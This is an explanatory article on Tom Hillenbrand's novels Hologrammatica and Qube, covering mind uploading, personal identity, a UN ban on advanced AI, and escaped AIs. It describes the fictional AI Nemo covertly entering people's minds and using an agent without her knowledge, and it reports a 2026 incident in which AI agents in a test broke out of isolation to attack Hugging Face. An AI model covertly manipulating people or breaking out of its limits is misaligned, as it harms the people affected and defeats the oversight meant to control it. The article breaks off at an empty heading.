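# Tom Hillenbrand's novels Hologrammatica and Qube: mind uploading and an escaped AI

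## What are the two novels, and what happens in them?

*Hologrammatica* and *Qube* are science-fiction thrillers by the German writer Tom Hillenbrand. The first is set in 2088 and the second in 2091, in a world where people with enough money can replace their brains with digital copies and move from one body to another. A United Nations agency enforces a worldwide ban on advanced artificial intelligence, because humanity once built such a system and lost control of it. Both books begin as detective stories, *Hologrammatica* with a missing programmer and *Qube* with an attempted murder, and both investigations lead towards an AI.

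Hillenbrand first became popular with a series of culinary crime novels about Xavier Kieffer, a chef from Luxembourg who becomes a detective by accident. He then turned to science fiction with *Drohnenland* (2014), published in English as *Drone State* in 2018. According to *Nothing but a Vessel?* (Henderson, 2024), a scholarly chapter on *Hologrammatica* and *Qube*, *Drohnenland* is set in 2049, when surveillance is constant and technology predicts what people will do. The novel won the Glauser Prize for the best German crime novel and the Kurd Laßwitz Prize for the best German science-fiction novel.

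Kiepenheuer & Witsch published *Hologrammatica* on 15 February 2018 and *Qube* on 13 February 2020, each as a 560-page paperback. A third novel, *Thanatopia*, continues the series. The publisher's pages for the two books list one sale of foreign rights for *Hologrammatica*, to the Russian house Gorodets, and none for *Qube*. The publisher offers English samples of both books, and the *Hologrammatica* sample, translated by Shaun Whiteside, covers the first 32 pages. In 2022, a Goodreads reader who knew no German reported that she had pasted the whole novel into translation software, one paragraph at a time.

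### The world of 2088

In *Hologrammatica*, Hillenbrand (2018) reveals the world through passing remarks by the narrator, Galahad Singh, who has always lived in it. Over breakfast in a Paris hotel, Singh reads that Death Valley has reached 71 degrees Celsius. Two new settlements near Yakutsk, in Siberia, will take in four million people at first and five times as many later. It is April, and in four or five weeks Paris will be too hot to bear.

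The city is also half empty. An epidemic has shrunk the population, and many survivors have moved to Siberia to get rich or escape the heat. Judging by a statistic Singh looks up, about four billion people are left in the world, roughly half of today's number. Ordinary employees can therefore afford an attic flat in the Marais. The old nation states have fallen apart, and the federations that replaced them sell passports to anyone who can pay. Luxembourg's ruling family, rich from mining asteroids, has moved its seat to a space station.

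Most of what people see in the novels' world is projected. The holonet, a network of holographic images, covers streets, rooms, clothes and faces. It hides scratches on furniture and creases in suits. Small companies that move to a new city every few months rent standard offices and project their usual décor, including a rubber plant, over them.

The projections come in numbered levels, and special goggles can strip the upper ones away. Singh wears a pair while he searches a flat in Paris, and sees that the parquet is more worn than it looked without them. Then he steps onto the balcony and cannot find the Eiffel Tower. He remembers that terrorists blew up the steel tower fifty years ago. Its replacement is a hologram with no physical structure beneath it, made twice as tall so that people can see it better, and his goggles have removed it. When he takes them off, the tower appears above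 the roofs, along with geraniums on the balcony opposite and advertisements on the house fronts.

Holograms have no weight, which limits their use as disguises. Singh considers projecting a huge turban over his cap for a costume party but gives up the idea because he would still move as if he were wearing only a cap.

### *Hologrammatica*

Singh is a quaestor, a private detective who searches for missing people. He lives in London, plays the saxophone and suffers from depression. One evening Pierrette Mumeishi, a lawyer from Paris, asks him to find Juliette Perrotte, a 37-year-old programmer who failed to appear at a meeting on 14 April. Mumeishi says she represents Perrotte's mother, but she forbids Singh to speak to the mother.

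Singh starts with Perrotte's flat. In the kitchen he finds an album of printed photographs. Someone has removed one picture but left its caption, "Unmistakeably father and daughter". While he is in the bedroom a stranger lets herself in, and he hides in the wardrobe. She is wearing an everyman suit, a holographic garment that slowly and constantly changes the wearer's face, hair and clothes. She shades a blank notepad with a pencil to bring out the imprint of an earlier note, tears off the sheet and leaves. Singh then shades the next page and makes out five letters, with some gaps.

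Perrotte works for Cryptocarbon, a firm that encrypts cogits, the digital copies of scanned human brains. Her encryption has three shells. The first prevents a cogit from being copied, the second prevents it from being run in a body, and the third hides its contents. Her manager had not thought of industrial espionage until Singh questioned him. He confirms that Perrotte is herself a quant, a person who has exchanged the organic brain for a small quantum computer that runs a cogit.

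At a party Perrotte had been invited to, Singh meets a woman who introduces herself as Francesca. Her body is a vessel, a clone that can receive a cogit, and she owns several. Francesca has heard that Perrotte had a great many vessels, and not for sex. Perrotte's mother is also rumored to be connected with the ruler of the asteroid belt, the richest man in the world. Later that night Francesca shows Singh ten lifeless bodies on tables, five male and five female, and asks which of the men he likes best. She leaves, and the man he chose walks in and asks to be called Francesco. They spend the night together. Francesca, or Francesco, is Fran Bittner, the main character of *Qube*.

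Singh returns to the flat and finds six passports in a biscuit tin. According to the publisher's summary, Perrotte had been in contact with a brilliant programmer, and the two were on the track of a great secret, but now the programmer seems to have kidnapped her. The longer Singh pursues the programmer, the more he doubts that his opponent is human. Readers on Goodreads describe a chase across much of the world and briefly into space, alongside a family story in which Singh's father wants him to take over the family company and Singh is looking for his missing brother, Percy.

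### *Qube*

Singh narrates his own story, but *Qube* (Hillenbrand, 2020) is told in the third person and has several main characters. It opens in London with Calvary Doyle, an investigative journalist, sitting outside a café on the Marylebone Road. He turns his head to look at a passer-by, so a bullet that would have killed him enters through his eye and lodges in a less vital part of his brain.

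The surgeon expects to save Doyle with an ordinary operation. Then a lawyer appears by hologram with a notarised instruction in which Doyle asks to become a quant if he suffers a serious brain injury. A messenger is already at the door with a qube, a small quantum computer, loaded with a copy of Doyle's brain. Half an hour later the operation is over and a nurse tips the organic brain into the recycler.

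Fran Bittner works for UNANPAI, the UN agency that enforces the ban on AI. Hillenbrand calls Bittner "she" or "he" depending on the body Bittner is using. Her director summons her to a log cabin in the Yukon, beyond the reach of the holonet, and gives her the case on paper. Doyle had made a documentary about the AI that once escaped human control, and the agency had been watching him. After a technology conference in La Paz in February, he travelled to fourteen cities and spent more than two weeks in space. He told his producer to book three film crews. During his first night in hospital, an explosion burnt out the building where he lived.

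Bittner follows Doyle through London and overhears why he looks so lost. Doyle had his brain scanned on 25 March, and the surgeons installed that copy in May, so he has lost everything he learned in the 38 days between. He kept his notes only on paper, and the fire destroyed them.

Two other strands also begin here. In a village that seems medieval, priests with metal bands set into their skulls choose a boy named Franek to serve their master, the Yellow Wizard, because he can sing in tune. Elsewhere a rich man, Clifford Torus, has a small-time dealer kidnapped in the hope of learning how to live for ever. According to the publisher's summary, Doyle had apparently found new information about the old disaster, and there may be a second qube with a dormant superintelligence in it. Bittner is soon searching for this qube, and has to find it before somebody switches it on.

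### Detection without faces or names

Detectives in this world have lost most of their usual means of identifying people. Many people choose their own names, such as Perrotte's manager, 77C Faucheux. Passports no longer carry photographs. A holomask can hide the wearer's face behind a projected one. Wearers are supposed to put on a coloured armband, but Singh has about fifty hacked masks that work without it. Surveillance software could once find anyone within seconds, but that ended after the Turing incident, when people lost control of the AI. The holonet soon deletes its data traces.

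A vessel is even harder to detect because it is flesh, with no projection to strip away. Singh reasons that in Perrotte's place he would have secretly ordered a clone, moved into it and left his own body somewhere safe, so that not even an intelligence service could find him.

Most of the traits by which we describe and find people are useless for Perrotte. Henderson concludes that they have become useless in general, which goes too far for the population of 2088, because only 10.3 million people, a quarter of one per cent, are quants. Everyone else still has one body under the mask, and the police can look beneath it with a court order. Henderson puts quants at about a tenth of the population in 2091, but in *Qube* Bittner thinks there are only a few million, because a qube alone costs half a million eurodollars.

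Singh falls back on what he knows of Perrotte's character. Even in hiding she has to eat, go out and satisfy desires, and he might recognise her habits. His software compares thousands of hours of street video with her picture and finds nothing. Her untidiness helps him more. She keeps toothpaste among the jam jars, so he reasons that she might keep anything in a biscuit tin, and he opens it. He also has a deadline to work with, because a quant must return to the original body within 21 days. Perrotte has been gone for three when he takes the case.

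In *Qube* the investigator, Bittner, is the one who is hard to identify. Bittner shadows Doyle in an everyman suit and chooses bodies to suit the task. Henderson observes that Bittner uses a woman's body to approach other women more easily. The case is difficult because Doyle, the witness, cannot say what he had discovered. He is alive and wants to know who shot him, but he has to investigate his own last five weeks as a stranger would.

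## How does mind uploading work in the novels, and does the person survive it?

In the novels, surgeons copy a person's brain, install the copy and throw the original away. Scientists first copied a whole human brain about forty years before the events of *Hologrammatica*. In that novel, Faucheux, the missing programmer's manager, tells Singh that nobody knows exactly how the brain works, only how to copy it and load the copy into an emulator, a program that imitates the brain's activity.

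To become a quant, a person first spends 24 hours in an artificial coma inside a special MRI scanner. Technicians use the detailed scan to build a cogit, which they load onto a qube. A surgeon then replaces the person's brain with the qube, which is the size of a walnut, and packs filler around it so that it doesn't rattle when the quant walks. Quants are called hollow-heads by everyone else, whom they call sponge-heads.

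A new quant keeps the same body and, as Bittner insists to her director, thinks and feels like any other person. Clifford Torus, the rich man in *Qube* who wants to live for ever, complains that the conversion makes nobody cleverer or faster. Its one everyday benefit is that a quant can spend some days in a vessel while the root body lies in a coma. The word "vessel" comes from Paul's letters to the Corinthians, where he writes of a treasure in earthen vessels.

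Owners have to store their vessels and fetch them when they need them. In *Qube*, Bittner could fly from Anchorage to London in under three hours, but she goes home to Berlin first because she will need all her vessels for the case. In London, now a man, Bittner looks in a mirror and for a fraction of a second expects to see the Eurasian woman he was the day before. Quants call this vessel vertigo. In some people it lasts for minutes, and a quant who also travels a lot can wake up not knowing where or who he is.

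### Doyle's operation

Doyle's operation in the prologue of *Qube* is quick because he has completed the slow part, the scan and the loading of the qube, in advance. While the ambulance is still on its way, the surgeon, Macklemore Sydensticker, studies a simulation of the wound and thinks that with luck Doyle may one day feed himself soup again. He becomes much more hopeful when the first real scans show that the bullet has stopped near the edge of the frontal lobe. He expects slight problems with movement, a narrower field of vision and perhaps some trouble with libido and impulse control, but, with a little luck, no serious damage to Doyle's thinking.

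The instruction that Doyle's lawyer presents covers any head injury that could affect his cognition, so it applies even if the surgeon's hopeful forecast is right. The lawyers threaten to sue, and the hospital's administrators are nervous. Sydensticker's assistant finds the instruction in order, along with the papers for the qube, which include a certificate from UNANPAI. Sydensticker deletes his plan, which he believes would have worked, and loads a standard routine called "total excision". When the nurse disposes of the brain, he mutters that it is a waste.

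### Is the man who wakes up Doyle?

Everyone treats him as Doyle. The director of UNANPAI tells Bittner that Doyle survived. Doyle's producer, Voltairine Urquhart, calls him Cal and scolds him like an old friend. He says "I" when he talks about the man who went into space, although he remembers nothing of the trip.

When Urquhart calls his condition amnesia, he corrects her. Amnesia can pass, but his missing 38 days were stored only in his organic brain and are gone for good. The dates in *Qube* do not quite agree. He says the operation was on 3 May, but according to the agency's file, the shooting happened the day before a flight he had booked for 6 May.

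He has lost less of his memory than his despair suggests. The conference in La Paz in February and several weeks of travel came before the scan, so he should still remember them. He recalls that the research began as a vague idea, and he thinks he meant to go into space. He has lost his memories of the space trip, from 2 to 19 April, and of the discovery that made him tell Urquhart his story would shake the world.

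Doyle knows about his scan only from his discharge papers, which name a clinic in Twickenham, and he says he never really wanted to become a quant. Yet a copy made on 25 March should remember deciding to have the scan and travelling to the clinic. The opening chapters do not explain why he has forgotten this too.

Whether he is the same person depends on what we think a person is. If memory and character are what matter, Doyle has survived. He has his childhood, his profession, his temper and all his plans up to late March, and he still has his own body except for the brain. Losing five weeks of memory is bad, but people lose weeks to head injuries and remain themselves.

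The order of events makes this harder to accept. For 38 days the cogit was a stored file, while Doyle went into space and made his discovery. Nobody would have said then that the file was Doyle. If Sydensticker had carried out his own plan, the man who woke up would probably have remembered the trip, and the qube would have stayed in its package. If someone had then started the cogit in another body, there would have been two men with the same childhood, and only one would have known the secret. Instead, the nurse tips the brain that held the secret into the recycler. On this view, the hospital ended a patient's life at his own request, although it could have saved him, and gave his body to a copy.

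Hillenbrand conveys some of this through the surgeon's regret, but he treats the matter as settled in the later chapters. When Urquhart covers her mouth in shock at the news of the conversion, Bittner is annoyed at what looks like prejudice, then concedes that she may be thinking of the lost memories. Doyle wants those memories back, but in these chapters he never asks whether he is still Doyle.

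### Twenty-one days

A quant who misses the 21-day deadline suffers a braincrash, in which the cogit's data structure breaks up completely and the vessel dies of anaphylactic shock, an extreme allergic reaction. A cogit that runs on a computer, without a body, breaks up the same way within milliseconds.

The two novels differ on how final this is. In *Hologrammatica*, Singh reasons that if Perrotte stayed away too long, she would not really be dead. Someone could restore her from a backup into her root body, and she would lose only the memories of those three weeks. In *Qube*, Torus believes that the comatose root body dies too, at practically the same moment as the cogit crashes, which would leave the backup no body to return to. Singh may be wrong, since he is not a quant and starts reading about uploads only later that day, or Hillenbrand may have made the rule stricter for the second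 book.

On either version, a backup protects against fewer dangers than it seems to. Doyle's copy could replace him because the bullet damaged the one organ a quant can do without. If the bullet had destroyed the rest of his body, the cogit could have lived on in a vessel for three weeks at most. The same limit applies when a quant's root body dies of old age, because it keeps ageing.

### The Descartes problem

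Nobody in the novels knows why a cogit needs its root body. Faucheux explains that neuroprogrammers named the puzzle after René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that mind and body are two different kinds of thing and so had to explain where they affect each other. Faucheux says that Descartes first suggested the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, and later God. This history is doubtful, because Descartes still defended the pineal gland in his last book, *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), and the explanation that God connects mind and body came from later followers such as Nicolas Malebranche.

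The name fits the puzzle better than it fits Descartes's own view, because he believed that a mind could exist without a body, and a cogit cannot. The novels' version is also stranger than his. A cogit depends on a body that has never contained any part of the cogit except a qube, and the link between them cannot run through the pineal gland or any other part of the original brain, because the surgeon has removed that brain.

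Torus has spent a great deal of money trying to learn why Gandhi Godspeed, a small-time dealer he kidnapped, is still alive on his 35th day in a vessel. Torus first suspected a rare gene. One of his companies bought the rights to Godspeed's DNA, and his scientists made vessels with the same genetic traits. A laboratory in India produced babies with that DNA, whose brains the staff might one day remove to see how long the children lasted. The DNA turned out to be ordinary. Godspeed owes his extra two weeks to modified cogit software, which a group called the Deathers gave him as payment for weapons.

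In Hillenbrand's account, software at least affects how long a cogit can stay away from the root body. Godspeed still needs his root body and is plainly afraid of crashing. But the fact that software makes a difference counts against Faucheux's suspicion that nature can't be tricked.

A full solution would allow a kind of immortality. If programmers could break the link, a quant could move into a new clone whenever the old one wore out, and the ageing of the root body would no longer matter. Faucheux imagines changing bodies every few decades, while Torus imagines doing it every few years, like replacing worn-out shoes. Faucheux expects the solution to take decades, perhaps centuries, but thinks uploading will become more popular the closer a solution seems.

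### What the encryption protects

People can steal a digital mind. Cryptocarbon's encryption has three nested shells, which a thief has to break in order. The software applies them during the first brain scan, so an unprotected cogit never exists. The keys also use quantum states that change as soon as a hacker looks at them.

A thief who breaks the outer shell can make a copy, but it is only a file. Breaking the second shell would let the thief run the copy in a vessel, where it would wake up as a person in the thief's power. The third shell would still keep the thief from looking through that person's memories.

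Godspeed, now a prisoner, has neglected this protection. At first he is fairly calm about the scalpels beside his chair, because his captors can only hurt a vessel. Then a holographic wall disappears, revealing his real body, which he had hidden, and four sleeping female clones. Torus says that a doctor will question him four times, and remarks that Godspeed must now wish he had encrypted his cogit properly. Because Godspeed can survive the death of a vessel, his captors can start again with the next one. The scene suggests that a cogit is easier to run than to read, since Torus would otherwise have little need to ask questions.

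### Why the novels have no armies of copies

Henderson compares the novels with Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a non-fiction book about a society of uploaded minds. Hanson, an economist, calls these brain emulations "ems". They run on computer hardware, mostly in virtual worlds, and their owners can copy them like any other software. Most of his predictions follow from cheap copying. Employers make thousands of copies of the best workers, wages fall towards the cost of running the hardware, and ems take over almost all work. An em can also copy itself for an afternoon's task and end the copy afterwards.

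Hillenbrand's rules prevent this economy from starting. An em needs only a computer, but a cogit crashes on one, so every running copy would need an expensive clone. Each person also has only one root body. Two copies cannot both return to it, and any copy that does not return dies after three weeks. Cogits also run no faster than brains. Cryptocarbon therefore cannot replace Perrotte, its missing chief programmer, with a copy, and uploading does not refill the half-empty cities.

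Copying is still possible under the rules, since otherwise Cryptocarbon would not need its outer shell. Henderson describes escorts in the novels, known as vessel vixens, who let the customer choose a body from a catalogue. For a complete memory erasure, the escort makes a backup beforehand and so keeps no memory of the meeting. Two copies of one person could presumably run side by side for up to 21 days. The limit confines copying to short uses, which suits a detective story in which a missing quant has to return to a particular body by a particular date.

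### Henderson's criticism

Henderson argues that the novels treat bodies as disposable. Bittner uses vessels as a means to an end, discards them when circumstances change and never seems at home in any of them. She writes that even the original body is "just one of many vessels". She thinks Hillenbrand leaves the old division between mind and body in place and does not explore how they affect each other. She asks whether a body's value might lie in being unique and irreplaceable.

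Her description fits Bittner's attitude better than it fits the world's rules, because a quant can replace any body except the root body. Godspeed cares little about the vessel in the chair, but he cries out when he sees his own heavy body on the table. In this respect, the 21-day rule already implies Henderson's answer to her question.

She is right that Hillenbrand uses the link mainly to set deadlines, though he does show mind and body affecting each other in some scenes. Vessel vertigo is one example. In another, Bittner watches a re-enactment of a mission he took part in three years earlier. Whichever body he wore then, the memory stiffens the neck of his current one and makes his hand shake so much that he has to put down his cup.

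The criticism of how the novels treat gender is stronger. People can order almost any body, yet the most popular vessels are small Asian women and strong Black men. Bittner switches between male and female, and Henderson finds no bodies in between and no new kinds. She is unsure whether Hillenbrand is exposing his characters' prejudices or sharing them, and suspects that a mass-market thriller has to stay with what readers recognise. A party in *Hologrammatica* supports her criticism, because the guests with an elephant's head or four arms have only dressed up as Indian gods for the evening, while Francesca's expensive vessel is a conventionally beautiful young woman. In the interrogation, however, Hillenbrand clearly wants the reader to notice the prejudice. The doctor prefers female clones and claims that women feel pain more keenly, but even Torus suspects a different motive.

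Henderson also asks what happens to the law when people can change bodies. Courts rely on knowing who someone is, and a suspect could move into another clone. She wonders whether shooting a vessel is murder or property damage. Doyle's case suggests that neither description is enough. He expects no second attack, because the people behind the first one already have what they wanted. They failed to kill him, at least by his own reckoning, but they wiped out the 38 days that mattered. Killing a vessel could do similar harm, since its owner would lose everything since the last backup.

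Identifying a quant is hard, but not as hard as she implies. A quant can change faces but has to return to one body, and whoever finds that body can wait beside it. Torus's people found Godspeed's body even though he had hidden it.

The problem is also smaller than Henderson's figures suggest. She says, without a page reference, that a tenth of the population are quants in 2091. That would be about 400 million, forty times the ten million Faucheux gives for 2088, and their qubes alone would have cost 200 trillion eurodollars. Bittner's estimate of a few million is far more plausible, although it looks a little low given Faucheux's figure and his claim that the number is rising fast.

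### Thanatopia

The third novel deals with the Deathers, the group whose software kept Godspeed alive. Torus describes them in *Qube* as people who load their cogits into clones and then kill themselves, hoping to learn what death is. They record the experience with a portable device and remember it after they return to their root bodies. The recording breaks off a few seconds before death, and they keep improving the software to get closer to the last moment.

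According to Kiepenheuer & Witsch's summary of *Thanatopia* (2025), the story begins in Vienna in 2095 with two dead women who look exactly alike. The novel itself opens in 2049, when Singh's missing brother Percy, then twelve, jumps from a boat off Crete. The investigation starts in December 2095, when police inspector Wenzel Landauer looks at a young woman his colleagues have pulled from the Danube. Her tongue is black with poison. In the mortuary, a forensic scientist shows him a photograph of her double, whom a walker found in a grave near Bratislava two days earlier. The police have biometric data for both women but cannot identify either. Landauer remembers his teachers at the police college promising that cameras and DNA sensors would practically end murder.

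His inquiries lead him to the Deathers, young people who kill clones of themselves again and again. Kiepenheuer & Witsch calls this "murder". Doyle's operation raises the same difficulty, although he lost 38 days and a Deather loses only a few seconds. In both cases, a mind goes on having experiences after it has been copied, and then stops. If Doyle survived, a Deather's death can be regarded as a very short gap in memory, but if the original Doyle died on the operating table, then a person dies each time.

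## How do the novels imagine a worldwide ban on advanced AI, and what do the escaped AIs do?

The ban exists because of Æther, a superintelligent computer that the United Nations ran to fight climate change. In *Qube*, Hillenbrand tells most of its history through *The Æther Mystery*, Doyle's documentary, which Bittner watches in a hotel lobby. According to the film, Æther started work in 2045 in an underground plant on the Île de la Possession, an uninhabited volcanic island between the Cape of Good Hope and Antarctica. No photographs of the plant exist, but a technician smuggled out a pencil sketch. It shows a spherical room, empty except for a pedestal holding a small blue cube, the qube on which Æther ran.

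Æther could analyse a problem as complex as climate change, devise technical solutions and carry them out itself. For a while the blue cube was a symbol of hope. Then, as Doyle puts it, Æther went mad, and UNANPAI bombed the island with cruise missiles. The attack stopped Æther but didn't destroy the cube, which was left buried under rubble.

The dates do not agree. Doyle's film places the end of Æther first in 2048 and then in 2045, and the novel's narrator puts the loss of control more than fifty years before 2091. The year 2048 fits the third novel, *Thanatopia*, best. Its prologue, in the extract from Kiepenheuer & Witsch, is set in the summer of 2049, and Singh's brother Percy remembers that the data network was down for several months the year before.

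Hillenbrand says very little about what Æther did. Percy isn't sure whether Æther, the climate computer, was hacked, did the hacking itself, or spread a virus because of a defect. He knows that people switched off the network along with Æther. The months offline are the only hardship he describes, and the shutdown, rather than the AI, may have caused them.

Doyle mentions that biological weapons contaminated the island but doesn't say who used them, and nobody in these chapters links them to the epidemic that emptied the world's cities. One Goodreads reader recalls that the epidemic killed so many people that it halted the climate disaster. Halting the disaster was Æther's task, but the chapters do not establish a connection between Æther and the epidemic. They also don't explain the dome of 1,618 light beams that appeared near Knossos in Crete in January 2049, which nobody can enter. Percy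 wonders whether the climate computer had something to do with the dome, then reflects that people had switched the computer off long before.

### Turing II

In 2088, the year of Singh's case, signs grew that someone had restarted the plant. UNANPAI sent a team, including Bittner, that found Æther fully operational. According to Doyle, humanity was saved only because the island's isolation kept Æther from connecting to the global networks. This time the soldiers fixed explosives to the cube as well as to the walls.

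Bittner knows what happened but does not tell the reader. He snorts at the film's re-enacted scenes and almost laughs when the cube starts to glow. Yet his director thinks Doyle came closer to the truth than almost anyone else. The UN and the federations that took part refuse to reveal who restarted the machine.

An expert in the film, wearing a T-shirt that says "IT IS OUT THERE", offers three theories. Æther may have been dormant for forty years and then restarted itself. A crime syndicate or a large company may have restarted it because that was easier than building a new AI. Or UNANPAI may have staged the whole affair because it was about to lose much of its budget after forty years without an AI.

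The novel's narrator says that somebody had the idea of switching Æther on again, which counts against the first theory. Bittner mutters that the crime syndicate theory is completely wrong. UNANPAI's budget rose sharply after Turing II, but that does not show that it arranged the incident, as the third theory claims.

### The treaty and the agency

The worldwide ban rests on a treaty called the *KI-Sperrvertrag*. Hillenbrand modelled the word on *Atomwaffensperrvertrag*, the German name for the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The two treaties work similarly. A nuclear bomb requires scarce material, which inspectors track, and in the novels the scarce material is the qube. The film's expert says the plans for an AI are as well known as those for the atomic bomb. Building an AI is still difficult because UNANPAI controls the use of qubes and registers all programmers. Even the qube that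 replaces Doyle's brain comes with the agency's certificate.

This control has an obvious weakness. Every quant carries a qube, the same kind of machine Æther ran on, so the agency has to keep track of millions of them. Hillenbrand does not say whether a qube the size of a walnut could run a superintelligence.

The regional federations have their own Turing laws, and several tightened them after Turing II. The name comes from Alan Turing, the mathematician who asked when we should regard a computer as intelligent. Bittner calls one illegal machine an "unlicensed" AI, so licences presumably exist, but nobody explains who can get one or what for.

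The film's expert calls UNANPAI the "AI Stasi", after East Germany's secret police. She says it may monitor anyone and operate in almost every federation without a court order. She is hardly neutral, but the agency's treatment of Doyle supports her. Although the director thinks Doyle will probably never build an AI, the agency's hackers have broken into his computers, and its London office had already set a date to burgle his flat and install cameras, with no mention of a warrant.

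The governments in the novels responded to their first incident with a ban, but no comparable treaty exists in late 2026, and companies build advanced AI openly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. According to ZeMKI's *An interview with Andreas Hepp on the OpenAI agents*, the incident renewed discussion about how to use powerful AI safely.

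### Files on paper

UNANPAI assumes that an AI could read anything stored on a computer, because no human can protect data well enough. Paper is out of its reach, so the agency keeps its most critical information in cardboard folders, in an archive that could date from the 1950s. Its director, Riverrhine Hardhouse, uses a rotary telephone. If Bittner finds signs of illegal AI, she must go to one of the agency's low-tech enclaves and report there without using any digital device.

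Working on paper is slow and conspicuous. Almost nobody else uses it, so Bittner has to finish the file in the car before she reaches the airport. Paper can also burn, which is how Doyle lost his notes after copying what the London office calls "the UNANPAI method".

### What computers may still do

In 2049 the voice assistant in Percy's earpiece suddenly becomes so stupid that it can barely find the football results. His father tells him that the UN has introduced worldwide rules on how independently a computer may think. Percy is annoyed because the assistant was never nearly as clever as Æther.

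Assistants are more useful by the time of *Hologrammatica*. Singh's assistant, an Amanuensis, recognises a Goya painting and books a hotel. He calls it a search engine on steroids and tells a client that even the best ones are not very clever. He also has a holographic John Coltrane that listens to him practising the saxophone and tells him to try again. Cars drive themselves, and Doyle's surgeon programs a robot to operate. All these systems carry out tasks people give them, while Æther worked out its own solutions and acted on them. The law probably draws the line somewhere between the two, although nobody quotes it.

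Singh is glad that the old surveillance software is gone, because otherwise he would have no job. But the cameras are still there. Millions of people film the streets from their houses or clothes, and a few thousand hours of video cost only a few cents. Software can still recognise faces. When Bittner photographs Doyle's producer in the street, his assistant has her name by the time she sits down on a bench.

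People can disappear because no system tracks everyone at once any more. This makes it harder for UNANPAI to find illegal programmers, which it has to do by shadowing and infiltrating them. It also helps an AI that relies on people, because its helpers can hide as easily as Singh's missing persons.

### The Knights of Seth

Bittner's previous assignment shows how the agency enforces the ban. She spent four months undercover in the Californian Hegemony with a sect called the Ordo Equester Sethiani, the Knights of Seth. Ordinary Sethians are harmless. They believe that the God other people worship is an evil underling who holds the true God captive, and they await a saviour named Seth. The knights were building a machine because they expected Seth to be born from its mind.

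Bittner and her team needed several weeks to prove that the knights had broken the treaty. The knights are now all in the Death Valley Open Penitentiary.

The operation succeeded, since the agency stopped the builders before they had an AI and had proof of what they had done. But it took an experienced agent four months to deal with one sect, and this was not the only attempt UNANPAI had foiled in three years. Prison is also unlikely to deter people who think they are bringing a god into the world.

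### Should people build another AI?

Bittner thinks the world has gone mad and is sure that Turing II is the cause. The agency's sociologists believe Æther's return reminded people that they could build another AI, and made many of them want to. Bittner finds this hard to accept, because she sees Turing II as a warning to hunt down illegal AI even more vigorously.

The sociologists' explanation is more convincing. Bittner describes the lesson people should have drawn, which may differ from the one they did draw. She was also on the island, whereas most people know the incident only from films in which an AI wakes up and soldiers destroy it before it harms anyone.

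According to Hardhouse, Doyle thinks that Æther was ultimately on humanity's side and that people should perhaps build a new AI. In the film, Doyle asks whether it was right to destroy what was, in a sense, an intelligent life form. He also introduces an Oxford professor, Attila Boisenberg, to support the idea that Æther could have been humanity's protector and friend. Doyle himself then walks into the lobby and Bittner switches off the film, so the reader never hears the professor's argument.

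Other people want a better, safer AI. They need not defend Æther, but they would have to explain how anyone could be sure of the aims of a machine far more intelligent than its builders. Doyle, by contrast, needs evidence of what Æther wanted, which is either secret or in ruins. The agency does not argue much better. Hardhouse sighs at the idea of a new AI, and Bittner calls it rubbish without giving a reason.

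Hillenbrand does not settle the dispute in these chapters, and neither do the descriptions of his books. The *Hologrammatica* audiobook description opens with the question of whether we would be willing to give up control if AI could solve the world's problems. The Belgian broadcaster BRF introduced *Thanatopia* as his newest book about AI, with the question of whether people would want to live for ever if AI made it possible. Both questions assume that AI might bring these benefits, but neither is an opinion on whether to ban it.

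### Nemo

Bittner's main opponent in *Qube* is an AI, Nemo, whose name is Latin for "nobody". It has no body and, as Henderson notes, appears in many shapes. She writes that it uses Bittner to achieve its goals, but does not say what they are or whether Nemo comes from the second qube that Bittner is trying to find. In the publisher's summary, the superintelligence in that qube is dormant, so Nemo must be either a different AI or the same one after someone has activated it.

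Nemo has no body, so it needs people to act for it. It chooses Bittner, without Bittner's knowledge, because Bittner can change body and gender to suit a task. Bittner is also a quant, a person with a computer for a brain, and Nemo can enter and manipulate any quant's mind despite all the safeguards. Faucheux had told Singh that it was basically impossible to crack a cogit.

This defeats the purpose of the paper files. Nemo cannot read them directly, but once Bittner has read the file, its contents are stored in a quantum computer. Hardhouse gave her the case partly because she is a quant, and Jocco Sweet, who wrote the report, is also a quant. Nemo could obtain the agency's secrets this way, though Henderson does not say that it does.

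Nemo is less good at understanding what people want. It transfers Bittner into the body of an extremely beautiful woman and expects her to be pleased, because it knows that she likes beautiful bodies. Bittner complains that this one is too perfect to be human, but Nemo cannot see how anything could be too perfect. The scene is comic, but it also bears on the hope for a safe AI, because Nemo has access to Bittner's mind and in this case wants to please her, yet still gets her wishes wrong.

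The final confrontation takes place inside a game. Since Nemo can feed experiences into quants' brains, neither the quants nor the reader can tell a person in a vessel from an avatar. Some of the crimes turn out to have been simulated. This is a problem for an agency that has to prove its cases, because a quant could honestly testify to something that never happened.

Henderson does not reveal who wins or whether Nemo survives. Ordinary life continues in *Thanatopia*, set four years later, where Inspector Landauer buys goulash soup at a drive-in and worries about missing lunch because of his weekly conference calls.

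### Does the plot support the ban?

Nemo is a good reason for a ban. It enters people's minds without their consent and makes an agent work for it without her knowledge, which would be wrong whatever its goals were. Turing II also supports a ban, if Doyle's film is right that Æther would have become unstoppable once it reached the networks.

The ban does not work very well. It failed to prevent Turing II, and in 2088 the ocean did more than the law to protect humanity. The prologue of *Thanatopia* also raises doubts about the film expert's claim that there was no AI anywhere for forty years after the first incident, which would be a considerable success for the ban.

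In the summer of 2049, Singh's father, Deepak, goes alone to a chapel on an uninhabited island off Crete. He connects a small red cube to a holographic projector and recites the Lord's Prayer in Chittagonian, a language from Bangladesh. A voice greets him by name. Formulas, construction plans and sketches of what look like fir trees appear in the air, and Deepak eagerly takes notes. Percy watches through a window and is struck by how submissive his father seems. On the way back, Percy receives a recorded message from a sender calling itself "Padua, Antonius", after the chapel's saint. He listens to it just before jumping into the sea.

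The prologue does not identify the voice. A Goodreads reader describes the adult Singh's father as the head of a multinational company who has recreated photosynthesis with plastic trees, so the plans may well have been useful. If the voice belongs to an AI, the ban had failed within about a year, and an AI was again working on the climate through a human, much as Nemo later does through Bittner.

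These failures show a gap in this particular ban. It keeps qubes away from people who might build an AI, but it lets anyone with enough money put a qube in their head, where Nemo can reach it. To close the gap, UNANPAI would have to ban quants, including Bittner. The failures do not show that the world would be better off without a ban. UNANPAI did stop the Knights of Seth, and a thriller is more likely to cover a ban's failures than forty quiet years.

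## How were the novels received in Germany, and which prizes did they win?

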